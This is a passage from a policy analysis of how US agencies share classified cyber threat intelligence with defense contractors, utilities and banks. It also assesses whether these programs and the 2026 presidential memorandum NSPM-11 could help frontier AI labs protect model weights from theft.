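In 2012 the program was open only to contractors that had clearances and could store classified material. The Pentagon estimated that about 2,650 companies qualified. It dropped the storage requirement in 2015, and by 2022 about 12,000 companies were eligible. A rule that took effect in April 2024 removed the facility clearance requirement, except for members that want classified reports.

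The Department of Defense gave several reasons. Applications had more than tripled, from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from companies that didn't qualify had risen from 10 to 45 percent. Smaller contractors tend to spend less on security, so a spy may find it easier to steal a weapon's design from a firm that makes one of its parts. The department also estimated that the duty to report hacks could apply to as many as 80,000 contractors, tens of thousands of which were not eligible for the government's warning program.

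The rule made all 80,000 contractors eligible, but few have joined. The department forecast that membership would grow from about 1,000 to 2,580 in the second year and 8,000 in the ninth. In May 2026, two years after the change, membership was about 1,300, according to *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026). The center had just ended a "brief pause" in admitting companies, which may explain some of the shortfall. Cost probably doesn't explain it, since members pay only a few hundred dollars for a certificate that lets them exchange encrypted email.

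The change is a useful precedent for labs because the Pentagon decided it could send a lot of threat intelligence to companies without clearances. But it didn't fix vague tear lines. One commenter on the draft rule asked for an "impact statement" with each uncleared release to explain why the information mattered. The department replied by citing its existing guides on privacy and classification, and elsewhere in the rule it described classified reports as the ones that provide "additional context".

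### NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, in a business park outside the agency's fence (NSA, 2021). The center is easier to join than the Pentagon's program. A company needs only an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. It emails the center and signs a short framework agreement (NSA, 2024). Enrollment can take less than 30 minutes. Members don't have to report incidents to the center, although their contracts may still require them to report incidents to the Pentagon.

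The center offers four services, and a company can take any or all of them:

- Protective DNS checks the website names that a company's machines look up, and blocks those linked to hackers.
- Attack surface management finds the company's systems that are visible from the internet, looks for weaknesses and ranks the repairs.
- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company's analysts a secure channel to NSA's, through which they receive non-public intelligence and can ask questions about it.
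- Automated penetration testing uses AI to attack the company's internal network, as an outsider or as a malicious employee with a valid password. NSA aims it at small businesses.

Protective DNS can put secret intelligence to use without anyone at the company reading it. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns a site's name into a numeric address. NSA's DNS filter combines commercial lists of dangerous sites with indicators that come partly from the agency's own interception of foreign signals. The security chief at the invented Lab A could not enter classified addresses into an ordinary firewall, but NSA could in principle add a hostile site's name to its filter without explaining why. The filter would miss a thief's software that sends files straight to a numeric address, since that requires no DNS lookup. Also, if a site stops working from inside one company just after a spy service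 sets it up, the service may guess that it is being monitored.

Companies give NSA threat information in return. Kristina Walter, the center's chief, says on an NSA page that industry is "just as important in painting our threat pictures" as other government agencies. That is plausible, because hackers who target Americans leave traces on company networks that an agency collecting intelligence abroad may never see.

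### Activity and results

Both programs report large figures. The ones below come from Kalka's slides, an undated NSA article, and an NSA flyer reposted as Cyber Florida's *National Secure Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2023).

| Program | Activity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Crime Center | 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 technical indicators sent out | Fiscal 2025 |
| Cyber Crime Center | 17,525 threat reports, and over 110,000 hours of free malware and forensic analysis | All years |
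| Cyber Crime Center | 46,000 threats blocked a month, with logs from more than 350 firewalls | As of 2026 |
| Cyber Crime Center | 231 flaws reported by volunteer researchers, 128 fixed | 2025 |
| NSA | 70 million DNS lookups handled a day, and billions blocked in total | Undated |
| NSA | More than a million network vulnerabilities found | To December 2023 |

These numbers show that the programs are active, but not that they have prevented intrusions. One infected laptop can look up the same hostile site thousands of times in a day, and each attempt may count as a block. Kalka also states that 95 percent of the center's threat data isn't available commercially. That is a good reason to want the data, but a rare indicator can still be useless to a company that the hackers behind it wouldn't target.

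According to the slides, fixing flaws saved about $1.3 billion in 2025. This figure appears to be the 128 fixed flaws multiplied by $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach given in the slides. The estimate is right only if each flaw would otherwise have led to a separate breach of average cost. If one in a hundred would have, the saving is about $13 million.

Comparing how often hackers break into members and into similar companies that haven't joined would be more convincing, but neither program's published figures include such a comparison. It would also be difficult to make, because members have better sensors and so probably notice more of their intrusions. When the Department of Defense justified the 2024 rule, it calculated that an application would cost $18.15. It also predicted that the program would "reduce the impact of cyber threat activity", but didn't estimate by how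 much.

GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the Pentagon with reducing the number of cyber incidents recorded by the teams that defend its own networks. The data on contractors are much worse. Contractors filed over 1,500 mandatory reports and 4,371 voluntary ones between 2015 and 2021. GAO estimated that 51 percent of the mandatory reports arrived more than four days after the company discovered the incident, and 20 percent arrived more than 20 days after. In about 55 percent of the mandatory reports, the company didn't know whether the attack had succeeded.

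Some of this is understandable, since a company often knows very little three days after finding a hacker. But when Russian intelligence hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, several contractors found the code on their systems and reported nothing, because they hadn't seen it run or seen data leave. The Cyber Crime Center can't enforce the deadline and must leave that to the official in charge of each contract. GAO later closed its recommendation on late reports after the Pentagon described new briefings and its free security services. In its note on the closure, GAO credited those services with reducing incidents at contractors but gave no figures.

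NSA says its intelligence sharing has exposed and remedied active hacking attempts by foreign states across hundreds of customers, which is the closest thing to evidence of results. NSA gives no examples, but it would be surprising if the claim were entirely false. The services probably help a machine shop with no security staff much more than they would help OpenAI.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* found that, for 5 of the 32 people checked, the Cyber Crime Center had shared threat data without verifying that their clearances were active. Members still needed clearances at the time. The center removed 429 users from the system during the audit.

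The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists 14 audits, evaluations and inspections from April to September 2025. None of their titles mentions the Collaboration Center. In one of them, outside accountants found that NSA's information security program did not meet the government's definition of "effective". That finding should interest a lab considering attack surface management, because signing up would let NSA compile a list of the lab's weak points.

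### How well the programs would suit a lab

The $200 million contracts of July 2025 would have qualified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for NSA's services, because any active Pentagon contract is enough. Anthropic's eligibility is doubtful now that the Pentagon has designated it a supply chain risk. The contracts don't show whether any of the labs has enrolled. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI of June 2026, promises AI firms similar support.

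The Cyber Crime Center's program is harder to get into, because a lab needs a covered system as well as a contract. The system must be unclassified and either owned by the lab or run on its behalf. A lab whose engineers do all their military work on the Pentagon's classified networks might have no such system, which would make it ineligible for the program's unclassified warnings despite its access to classified information.

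Suppose Lab A does qualify, because it keeps unclassified Air Force repair manuals on 20 servers in Virginia. Its model weights are on thousands of other servers in Nevada. The center sends Lab A an internet address that Country X's hackers are using. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, members may use such information only on covered systems in the United States, or on American networks that provide "operationally critical support", which means transport and logistics that the military needs in a crisis. So Lab A's security chief can block the address in Virginia but needs the government's written permission to block it in Nevada.

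The lab could avoid this by putting the manuals on the same system as the weights, but then the reporting duties would cover that system too, and the lab would have to give the Pentagon access to it for forensic work. Few labs would want that, and storing the manuals with the weights would be poor security anyway. If the government designated Lab A's model as critical to planning airlifts, the servers that run it might qualify as operationally critical, but a letter of permission seems much simpler.

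Other conditions would limit how a lab could use the information. Unless the government agrees to an exception, a member may share it only with US citizens inside the company who need it, and some of the engineers who run a lab's servers are probably not US citizens. If the weights are on a cloud company's machines, the lab needs approval before passing the warning to that company. Members also may not build the information into their products, so a lab could not use it to train a model it sells for detecting hackers.

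NSA's public description of its services doesn't limit them to systems that hold government data, though the agreement that companies sign might. NSA scans whatever a company has exposed to the internet, which for a frontier lab could include the servers that run its models for customers. A lab can already buy scans and DNS filters and test its defenses with its own models, but it can't get NSA's intelligence elsewhere. NSA describes that intelligence as specific to the defense industrial base, and only NSA and its partners know whether it includes much about people trying to steal model weights.

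Both programs also focus on hacking. They can supply technical indicators, attackers' methods, and perhaps warnings about a supplier's compromised software. A report that a cooling technician has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer is a counterintelligence matter and would more naturally go to the FBI. The regulation defines a cyber incident as something done "through the use of computer networks", so a contractor that found a recorder behind a television would not have to report it to the Cyber Crime Center.

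## Threat sharing with banks and power companies

Most banks and power companies have no classified contract, so the rules for military suppliers give agencies no reason to show them secrets. But millions of people would suffer if the payment system or the grid failed, and since 2010 the government has treated that risk as a reason in itself to share secrets with these companies. Some of their staff can now get clearances. The government has also built two programs that use classified intelligence to protect a company's network without showing it to the company. This approach could suit a frontier lab, where few of the people who run the servers have clearances.

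### Clearances without a contract

In a 2010 GAO survey of 56 industry representatives, only 27 percent said they were getting timely and actionable cyber threat warnings from the government to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). Industry officials also complained that they lacked access to classified information. That August, President Obama ordered a program to share it with state and local governments and private companies, and put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge.

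Obama went further in February 2013 with Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. He told DHS to speed up security clearances for suitable employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. The order defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

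To get one of these clearances, normally at the Secret level, an employee needs a government official's nomination and goes through the usual background investigation. Protecting infrastructure counts as a need-to-know, even without a contract. But the employer can't store classified papers, so the employee usually has to read them, or hear a briefing, at a government office.

In an emergency the government can move much faster. From September 2012, hackers repeatedly knocked the websites of large American banks offline. An FBI official told Reuters that in April 2013 the bureau gave temporary clearances to scores of bank employees and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video briefing on who was responsible. Prosecutors didn't publicly charge anyone until about three years later, when they indicted seven Iranians in 2016. Knowing who was responsible would have helped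 the banks judge how long the attacks might last, but wouldn't have stopped them. For the invented Lab A, which had about three months between the report and the release of its model, a temporary clearance would be much more useful than one that takes 104 days.

Obama's 2013 order also sought better unclassified warnings. It required officials to arrange for timely unclassified reports that "identify a specific targeted entity", and to get them to the target quickly. This part of the order isn't limited to critical infrastructure. Lab A's tear line, which mentioned no lab, is the kind of notice Obama was trying to replace. But the order also requires agencies to protect their sources and methods, and it gives companies no right they can enforce in court, so an agency could still send Lab A the vague version.

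Under the 2013 order, companies that wanted to hold classified information themselves still had to go through the ordinary industrial security program. Obama changed that program two years later with Executive Order 13691. The order also encourages companies to form "information sharing and analysis organizations", groups that pool what their members know about cyber threats. Members may organize around an industry, a region or "any other affinity" (Federal Register, 2015). AI labs could therefore form a group even if no one has designated them critical infrastructure.

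The order lets a DHS cybersecurity center sign voluntary agreements with these groups, and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether the groups and their members qualify for personnel and facility clearances. DHS may inspect the companies it clears or ask the Pentagon to do so, and it writes the part of the program's manual that covers them. In effect, an agreement to protect infrastructure replaces the military contract, and a lab would need roughly the same arrangement. But the director of national intelligence still controls access to compartmented intelligence, so DHS alone could not show Lab A the report based on information from a spy and intercepted calls.

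### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

Clearing more people is slow, and a cleared security chief still can't type a classified address into an ordinary firewall. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS) avoids both problems by giving the classified data to a provider, usually a telecommunications company, which uses it to filter its customers' traffic. The Pentagon and DHS began ECS as a pilot for military suppliers in 2012. In 2013, Obama ordered DHS to extend it to all 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, later ran it.

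Suppose an American agency learns that Country X's hackers plan to send stolen files to a website with a harmless-looking name. The agency gives the name to DHS, where an analyst checks that it is relevant and looks for personal data to remove. DHS then sends it over a classified connection to the provider, whose cleared staff load it into their filtering equipment. A week later, a hacked machine at a customer's office looks up the name. The equipment blocks the lookup, a technique called sinkholing, so the machine never reaches the site. The customer learns that the provider blocked something and can clean the machine, but doesn't learn how the site was identified as a threat.

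DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* describes sinkholing and email filtering. A later service, netflow analysis, examines records of which machines connected to each other, so it could catch a thief who connects to a numeric address without looking up a domain name. CISA stressed in *Detection and Prevention* that ECS was "not a threat feed", meaning that customers were buying protection and would not get a list of threats to study.

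The information can be classified up to Top Secret and can include compartmented intelligence. A provider's filter could therefore use the addresses in Lab A's most secret report, even though Lab A's security chief, who has a Secret clearance, could read only the two-sentence version.

The early results were poor. By May 2014 the program protected 40 critical infrastructure organizations, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). As of March that year, participants came from only three of the 16 sectors: defense, energy and communications. Only two providers were operating, and DHS had added none since taking over the program in February 2013. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to run the filters for their own networks, but most lacked the required security. Vetting a company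 could take eight months.

The quality of the intelligence was a more serious problem. DHS sent providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider complained that some were redundant, that the format varied, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS analysts reviewed everything by hand and could not check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the program. DHS agreed to build an automated system. If that provider was right that most of the indicators were available elsewhere, customers were getting little benefit from the secrecy.

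It is unclear whether ECS still runs. CISA (2021) described it as open to any organization based in the United States. Federal News Network (2023) reported that CISA was planning to replace similar email filters, which protected federal agencies, with commercial and unclassified services. The program's privacy assessment, CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, is now in the agency's archive of outdated material, though that doesn't prove the program has ended. As late as July 2025 the telecommunications company Lumen was still advertising ECS on its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, which described Lumen as one of three approved carriers. A lab could probably find out whether ECS is still available by calling Lumen's sales line.

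### The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) sends records of power companies' network traffic to a government laboratory that already has access to classified intelligence, whereas ECS sends the intelligence to a provider that handles the customer's traffic. The Department of Energy developed CRISP, and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center manages it with the participating utilities. The center is part of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

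Each utility installs a sensor just outside the firewall of its business network. The sensor records incoming and outgoing traffic and sends the encrypted data to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. Analysts there compare the data with threat information that includes classified intelligence.

Suppose a machine on a utility's network connects at two in the morning to an address that Country X's service plans to use, and sends out a large file. The utility's sensor records the connection, but nobody there recognizes the address. At the laboratory, the record matches an entry on a classified list. The analysts then have to write a warning that is useful to the utility but doesn't reveal the source. They might say that a particular machine made a suspicious connection at a particular time and that the utility should isolate it. The details of the connection come from the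 utility's own network, so they are much easier to release than a list of addresses an American agency is watching. The electricity center can also warn other utilities without naming the one concerned.

Because the laboratory has records from many companies, its analysts can also notice when the same unknown party probes six utilities, even if no single utility would have found the probing significant. They can search past records too, which a filter that only blocks new connections can't do. If an agency learns in March about an address that hackers have used since January, the analysts can check the stored records for earlier connections to it.

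CRISP appears to be still running, since NERC included it in its 2026 budget. According to the Department of Energy, participating utilities serve about 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States. That is far better coverage than ECS had in 2014, but a few large utilities can account for many customers, and coverage doesn't measure how many intrusions the program has caught. Participants also have to pay, which is harder for small rural utilities.

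CRISP's sensors also sit outside the firewall, so they can't detect a hacker moving between machines inside, and they were built for office networks rather than for the equipment that controls power plants. Skilled attackers avoid addresses that look foreign. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure companies through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, so its traffic seemed to come from ordinary places. A classified list helps against this only if an agency knows which routers the hackers are currently using.

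### Late and over-classified warnings

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) suggests that the complaints of 2010 persisted 13 years later. GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including the electricity center. Thirteen of the 21 said that limited sharing of classified or sensitive information was a problem. Ten said that information came late, and nine that it wasn't actionable. One outside partner told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. With the same delay, Lab A would be briefed two months after its model went on sale.

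GAO counted complaints, so its figures don't measure how long a typical warning takes. But GAO reported that nine of the 13 organizations that complained about classified material were federal agencies. These agencies are responsible for helping industry and have no commercial reason to exaggerate. Department of Transportation officials said that only companies with cleared staff could attend some classified briefings. A company without cleared staff might learn only that a briefing had taken place.

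All 14 agencies acknowledged that they hadn't fully solved these problems. GAO also criticized the White House's plan for addressing them because it had no measures of results, such as whether better sharing reduces harm. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates policy for the president, disagreed with GAO's recommendation to create such measures. A lack of measured results also makes it hard to judge the Pentagon's programs for military suppliers.

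Inspectors general who reviewed information sharing in 2021 and 2022 found that it had improved within the government but still faced obstacles (Government Executive, 2024). In 2025 GAO described CISA's plans to make it easier to extract and release the unclassified parts of indicators held on classified systems. This would help with the slowest step in both ECS and CRISP, which is turning classified intelligence into something companies can use.

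However, CISA has fewer people to do this work, so this is a bad time for a lab to ask it to run something like CRISP for AI. The agency lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. CISA's proposed budget for the next fiscal year would eliminate 301 vacant positions and take roughly $29 million from the Joint Collaborative Environment and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, Cybersecurity Dive reported, though CISA expects to recoup that money through contract efficiencies.

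### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies often know about attacks before the government does, but their lawyers may worry about telling anyone. Congress tried to reassure them with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (which is separate from the agency CISA, despite the shared initials). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information under its terms, exempts that information from federal and state disclosure laws, and lets competitors exchange it without breaking antitrust law. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

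The Act covers private companies, so it already applies to frontier labs. If OpenAI found that hackers were probing its servers from a certain address, it could tell Anthropic and Google without worrying that a court would treat the message as collusion. The Act wouldn't protect an agreement on prices or on which models to release. A lab that reports a threat to the government generally has to use the channel that DHS operates to keep its protection from lawsuits, so emailing a contact at NSA is riskier. Under the Act, receiving a warning doesn't create a legal duty to act on it.

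Agencies must have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified threat information with companies, but this doesn't entitle any particular company to classified information. The main product of the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which CISA's computers exchange indicators directly with those of members. Some indicators come from classified programs, but the indicators themselves must be unclassified. The DHS inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022.

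The Act's definitions fit some threats to labs better than others. The Act plainly covers a hacker who tries to copy weights over a network. It probably doesn't cover a spy who hides a recorder in a conference room, because it is about threats to information systems. Distillation is harder to classify, because Congress excluded conduct that *only* breaks consumer terms of service, and a foreign company that signs up for a chatbot and asks it millions of questions may be doing little else. If the company uses stolen accounts or gets around technical limits, the lab has a better case that the Act applies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and some observers want Congress to widen its definitions.

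The Act's legal status has been precarious since its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that ran to September 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, so it also covered the gaps (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap spending bill then moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

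By late November Congress hadn't renewed the Act again. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any long renewal to include limits on past practices at CISA that he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration has asked for a simple extension, and 35 business groups wrote to Congress on November 1 to ask for a ten-year one.

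Mayer Brown (2025) advised during the first gap that if the Act lapses, companies will keep their protection for anything they shared while it was in force. For new exchanges, they could fall back on an older antitrust policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service warns that sharing might decline and that the market for some security services could collapse. The only direct evidence comes from the security chief of the health industry's sharing center, who said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. But that lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies presumably expected Congress to fix it, so a permanent expiry could have a much larger effect.

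Agencies could warn companies before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and could still do so if it lapsed, so a lab could continue to receive classified intelligence. A lapse would mainly make the lab more cautious about sending information back to agencies and sharing it with rivals.

### Whether AI labs count as critical infrastructure

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A lab could most naturally claim to belong to the information technology sector, and labs with Pentagon contracts could also claim to belong to the defense industrial base. The definition of critical infrastructure fits AI labs awkwardly, because it depends on what would happen if a system stopped working or were destroyed. Theft of a model's weights might do the country great harm even though the original model would keep working.

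A lab could instead argue that hospitals, banks and government agencies increasingly depend on its models, so a long outage would do serious damage. This is plausible for the largest labs and will probably become more so. But they would then get the status for a reason that has little to do with theft, and the agency in charge might focus on keeping the service running.

The 2013 order also requires DHS to keep a list of the infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic, and to give that infrastructure priority for clearances. But DHS may not list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, and ChatGPT and Claude look very much like both. So even if DHS accepted a lab as critical infrastructure, the lab's staff might have to wait behind a power company's staff for clearances.

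An AI lab can get quite a lot of threat information without being labeled critical infrastructure. HSToday reported that DHS opened ECS to all public and private organizations based in the United States. The 2015 Act and the sharing groups in Obama's second order are also open to companies of any kind. The label matters mostly for individual clearances, and the government could make an exception for those.

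### Which design would suit a lab

Lab A's Top Secret report contained three useful facts, and each route could do something different with them.

| Fact in the report | Security chief with a Secret clearance | ECS filter | Monitoring like CRISP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three internet addresses | Can't see them | Can detect connections to them | Can find machines that have contacted them, as far back as the records go |
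| A recruited technician | Learns that a maintenance contractor is involved, but not which one | No use | No use, unless a device the technician plants contacts a known address |
| A plan to steal the model before June | Can move staff and money to protect it | No use | Analysts can watch the lab's traffic more closely |

Against hackers, the choice between automatic blocking and monitoring like CRISP's depends partly on speed. Automatic blocking is better once a model is being copied out, because the transfer can finish in a few hours over a fast connection. If analysts in Washington State spotted it the next morning and then needed a day to get permission to disclose it, they would be too late to stop the theft. But hackers often spend weeks inside a network before they reach what they want, and monitoring has a decent chance of noticing them during that time, especially if they are trying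 the same thing at several labs.

Monitoring would raise greater privacy concerns for an AI developer than for a utility. A power company's office traffic reveals little about the households that buy its electricity. The traffic of an AI developer that serves hundreds of millions of people would show which internet addresses use its models and when, including addresses used by foreign governments and journalists. Giving those records to a laboratory that works with American intelligence would be hard to explain to customers in France. The developer could reduce the problem by putting sensors only around its research systems and on outgoing connections from the servers that store its model weights, since those servers should have few reasons to contact unfamiliar addresses.

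Both existing programs also depend on the company's traffic passing through a point where a provider or a sensor can monitor it. Many of a lab's most important machines are in data centers run by Microsoft, Amazon or Google. These companies already have cleared staff and secure rooms, so they could compare a lab's traffic with classified indicators and block a transfer in progress. The lab would need no clearances and would never see the indicators. But all three companies also sell their own AI models, and a lab might not want a competitor's security team watching its research network more closely than it already can.

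A cloud company acting as a cleared filter is probably the best fit for stopping theft over a network, but it wouldn't stop the technician who maintains the cooling equipment. Someone at the lab with the authority to act would need to be told the technician's name. A temporary clearance and a briefing at an FBI office, like the ones the banks got in 2013, could get the name to that person before June if the agency with the source agreed.

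## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security

President Obama's orders gave agencies a reason to share secrets with companies that had no classified contract. President Trump gave them a similar reason to share with AI labs on June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but one paragraph, section 4(c), is about protecting the companies that build it. That paragraph is the closest American labs have come to a presidential promise of threat intelligence, though the promise is fairly weak.

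### What section 4(c) orders

Trump gave four officials 120 days, until October 3, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the country's most advanced AI. The officials are the secretaries of war and energy and the directors of national intelligence and NSA. They are to act "through the AI Security Center" and consult the president's science adviser. The center is part of NSA, so the phrase probably applies to NSA's director rather than the energy secretary, but it makes the center the obvious contact for a lab.

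Paul Nakasone announced the center in September 2023, when he ran NSA. Much of its public work has been unclassified guidance. In 2024, for example, it advised organizations to keep model weights in separate, tightly restricted storage.

Under section 4(c), a partnership "may include" six kinds of help:

- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
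- assistance with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
- technical support like the support that defense suppliers get.

The paragraph names only one threat, distillation. The memorandum never mentions model weights, although its definition of "AI security" includes keeping AI systems confidential, which must cover weights.

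Some of this help could use secret intelligence without revealing it to anyone at the lab. Suppose NSA learns from intercepted calls that Country X's hackers break into data centers through cooling-control software. NSA testers could try the same route at a hypothetical Lab A and report that it worked. Lab A would then fix the vulnerability without learning that a foreign service had been using it.

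Vetting might help even more, because it could keep out the recruited technician. If agencies routinely checked the names of all outside workers at Lab A's data centers against classified files and returned only a yes or a no, the technician's rejection in March would look like any other. But the checks would have to be routine already, because if Lab A first sent its list a week after Country X's planning meeting, the timing would reveal the source. Innocent people would also lose work without learning why. The memorandum doesn't define "assisting with personnel vetting", so it may mean checks like these or only advice on running better background checks.

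The directors of the FBI and the CIA both received the memorandum, but neither has a task under section 4(c). The FBI would handle the technician's case, and the report on Country X's meeting could easily come from the CIA. The director of national intelligence oversees the whole intelligence community and could bring both agencies in, but a lab whose partner is NSA can't assume that NSA may pass on another agency's secrets.

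The energy secretary is a useful choice because the Department of Energy developed CRISP, the monitoring program for power companies, and would be well placed to offer AI labs something similar.

### What it leaves out

The four officials must develop partnerships, but they don't have to include threat intelligence in any of them. An agreement to do joint research on secure chips would satisfy the order. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, reads section 4(c) as voluntary for companies. The section is also close to voluntary for the agencies, since the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If NSA knew of the plot against Lab A and didn't warn the company, Lab A would have no claim under NSPM-11.

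Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, an intelligence agency that learns of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone generally has to warn the intended victim. This duty to warn doesn't cover the theft of a company's files. Trump didn't order a similar duty to warn AI labs, though he could have done so with exceptions to protect sources.

The memorandum also contains no route to a clearance. It does help with need-to-know, which was the obstacle for labs whose only classified work was a task such as planning aircraft repairs. Since June 5, helping companies secure advanced AI has been an authorized government function by order of the president. An official who wants to show Lab A's security chief a report about Country X now has a respectable legal argument for doing so. But the chief still needs a personnel clearance, and the company needs a sponsor and a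 facility clearance to hold the report. An agency could write a partnership agreement that serves as the basis for both, but nothing requires it to do so.

Another part of the memorandum might lead to more cleared people at labs. Trump told the government's personnel office to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, also within 120 days, to help with national security problems. Presumably some of these experts will work at labs and some will need clearances. Like the OpenAI executive who joined the Army reserve, they wouldn't be able to take what they read back to their employers.

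Section 4(c) also creates no permanent body, makes no single official responsible for the result, provides no money, and requires no report to Congress. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so a lab might hear from four agencies about the same threat, or from none because each assumed another had called. Some researchers have proposed a standing center shared by the government and the labs, which would avoid this.

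### The memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of October 24, 2024. NSM-25 is much longer than NSPM-11 and contains more on spying and less on informing companies.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to American AI | Insiders, hacking, research collaborations and investment schemes | Distillation, and adversaries in general |
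| What spies should collect | A review of intelligence priorities, to get better at spotting threats to American AI | More on foreign countries' own AI |
| Help for companies | "Appropriate Government assistance", as necessary | Partnerships within 120 days |
| Threat information for labs | Unclassified guidance, where appropriate | Threat intelligence, as one possible part of a partnership |
| Who deals with labs | The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, for most testing | NSA and three other agencies, for security |
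| Clearances | Faster ones for experts joining the government | Not mentioned |

A lab that wants warnings would prefer Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, to Biden's, because it explicitly lists threat intelligence and sets a date. But agencies can share only what they have collected. Biden gave the National Security Council's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review whether US intelligence agencies were doing enough to find foreign threats to the AI industry. He also ordered a list of the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could compromise them. Trump's memorandum instead gives priority to intelligence on foreign AI technologies and policies, and its plan for sharing the findings concerns allies and partners. Such intelligence would help Washington judge how good another country's models are, but would do much less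 to reveal that the country has recruited someone inside the United States.

The importance of the change is hard to judge, partly because the intelligence priorities are classified. The 90-day review was due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office. If officials finished it and raised the priority of threats to AI companies, cancelling NSM-25 wouldn't automatically lower that priority.

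Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, was also more precise about what needed protecting. It uses the term "critical technical artifacts" for things that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful model, and weights are the clearest example. It also made attracting skilled noncitizens a national security priority. NSPM-11 has no such provision, so nothing in it would discourage an official from limiting a partnership to American citizens.

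### The October 3 deadline

None of the four officials appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) by October 3 or in the two months since. There is no public list of members, no model agreement, and no description of what a company would receive.

Trump ordered the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and NSA's web page for the AI Security Center is now titled *Super Intelligence Security Center*. On the page, NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry and invites companies to become partners, but it names no lab. The center's stated purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, and Lab A's commercial servers in Nevada are not obviously part of either.

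Secret partnerships may well exist. A lab with customers in France might not want to advertise that it works with NSA, and NSA would rather Country X didn't know which labs it warns. The Next Web notes in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* that the memorandum also has a classified annex, due by September 3. In early August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc".

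The lack of public information is only weak evidence that no intelligence is being shared. It is stronger evidence that no program is open to every willing company, because such a program would normally publish its terms, as the Pentagon and NSA do for military suppliers. It seems quite likely that the government quietly shares some intelligence with labs that already have good contacts there, while a smaller lab would have trouble finding out what to ask for.

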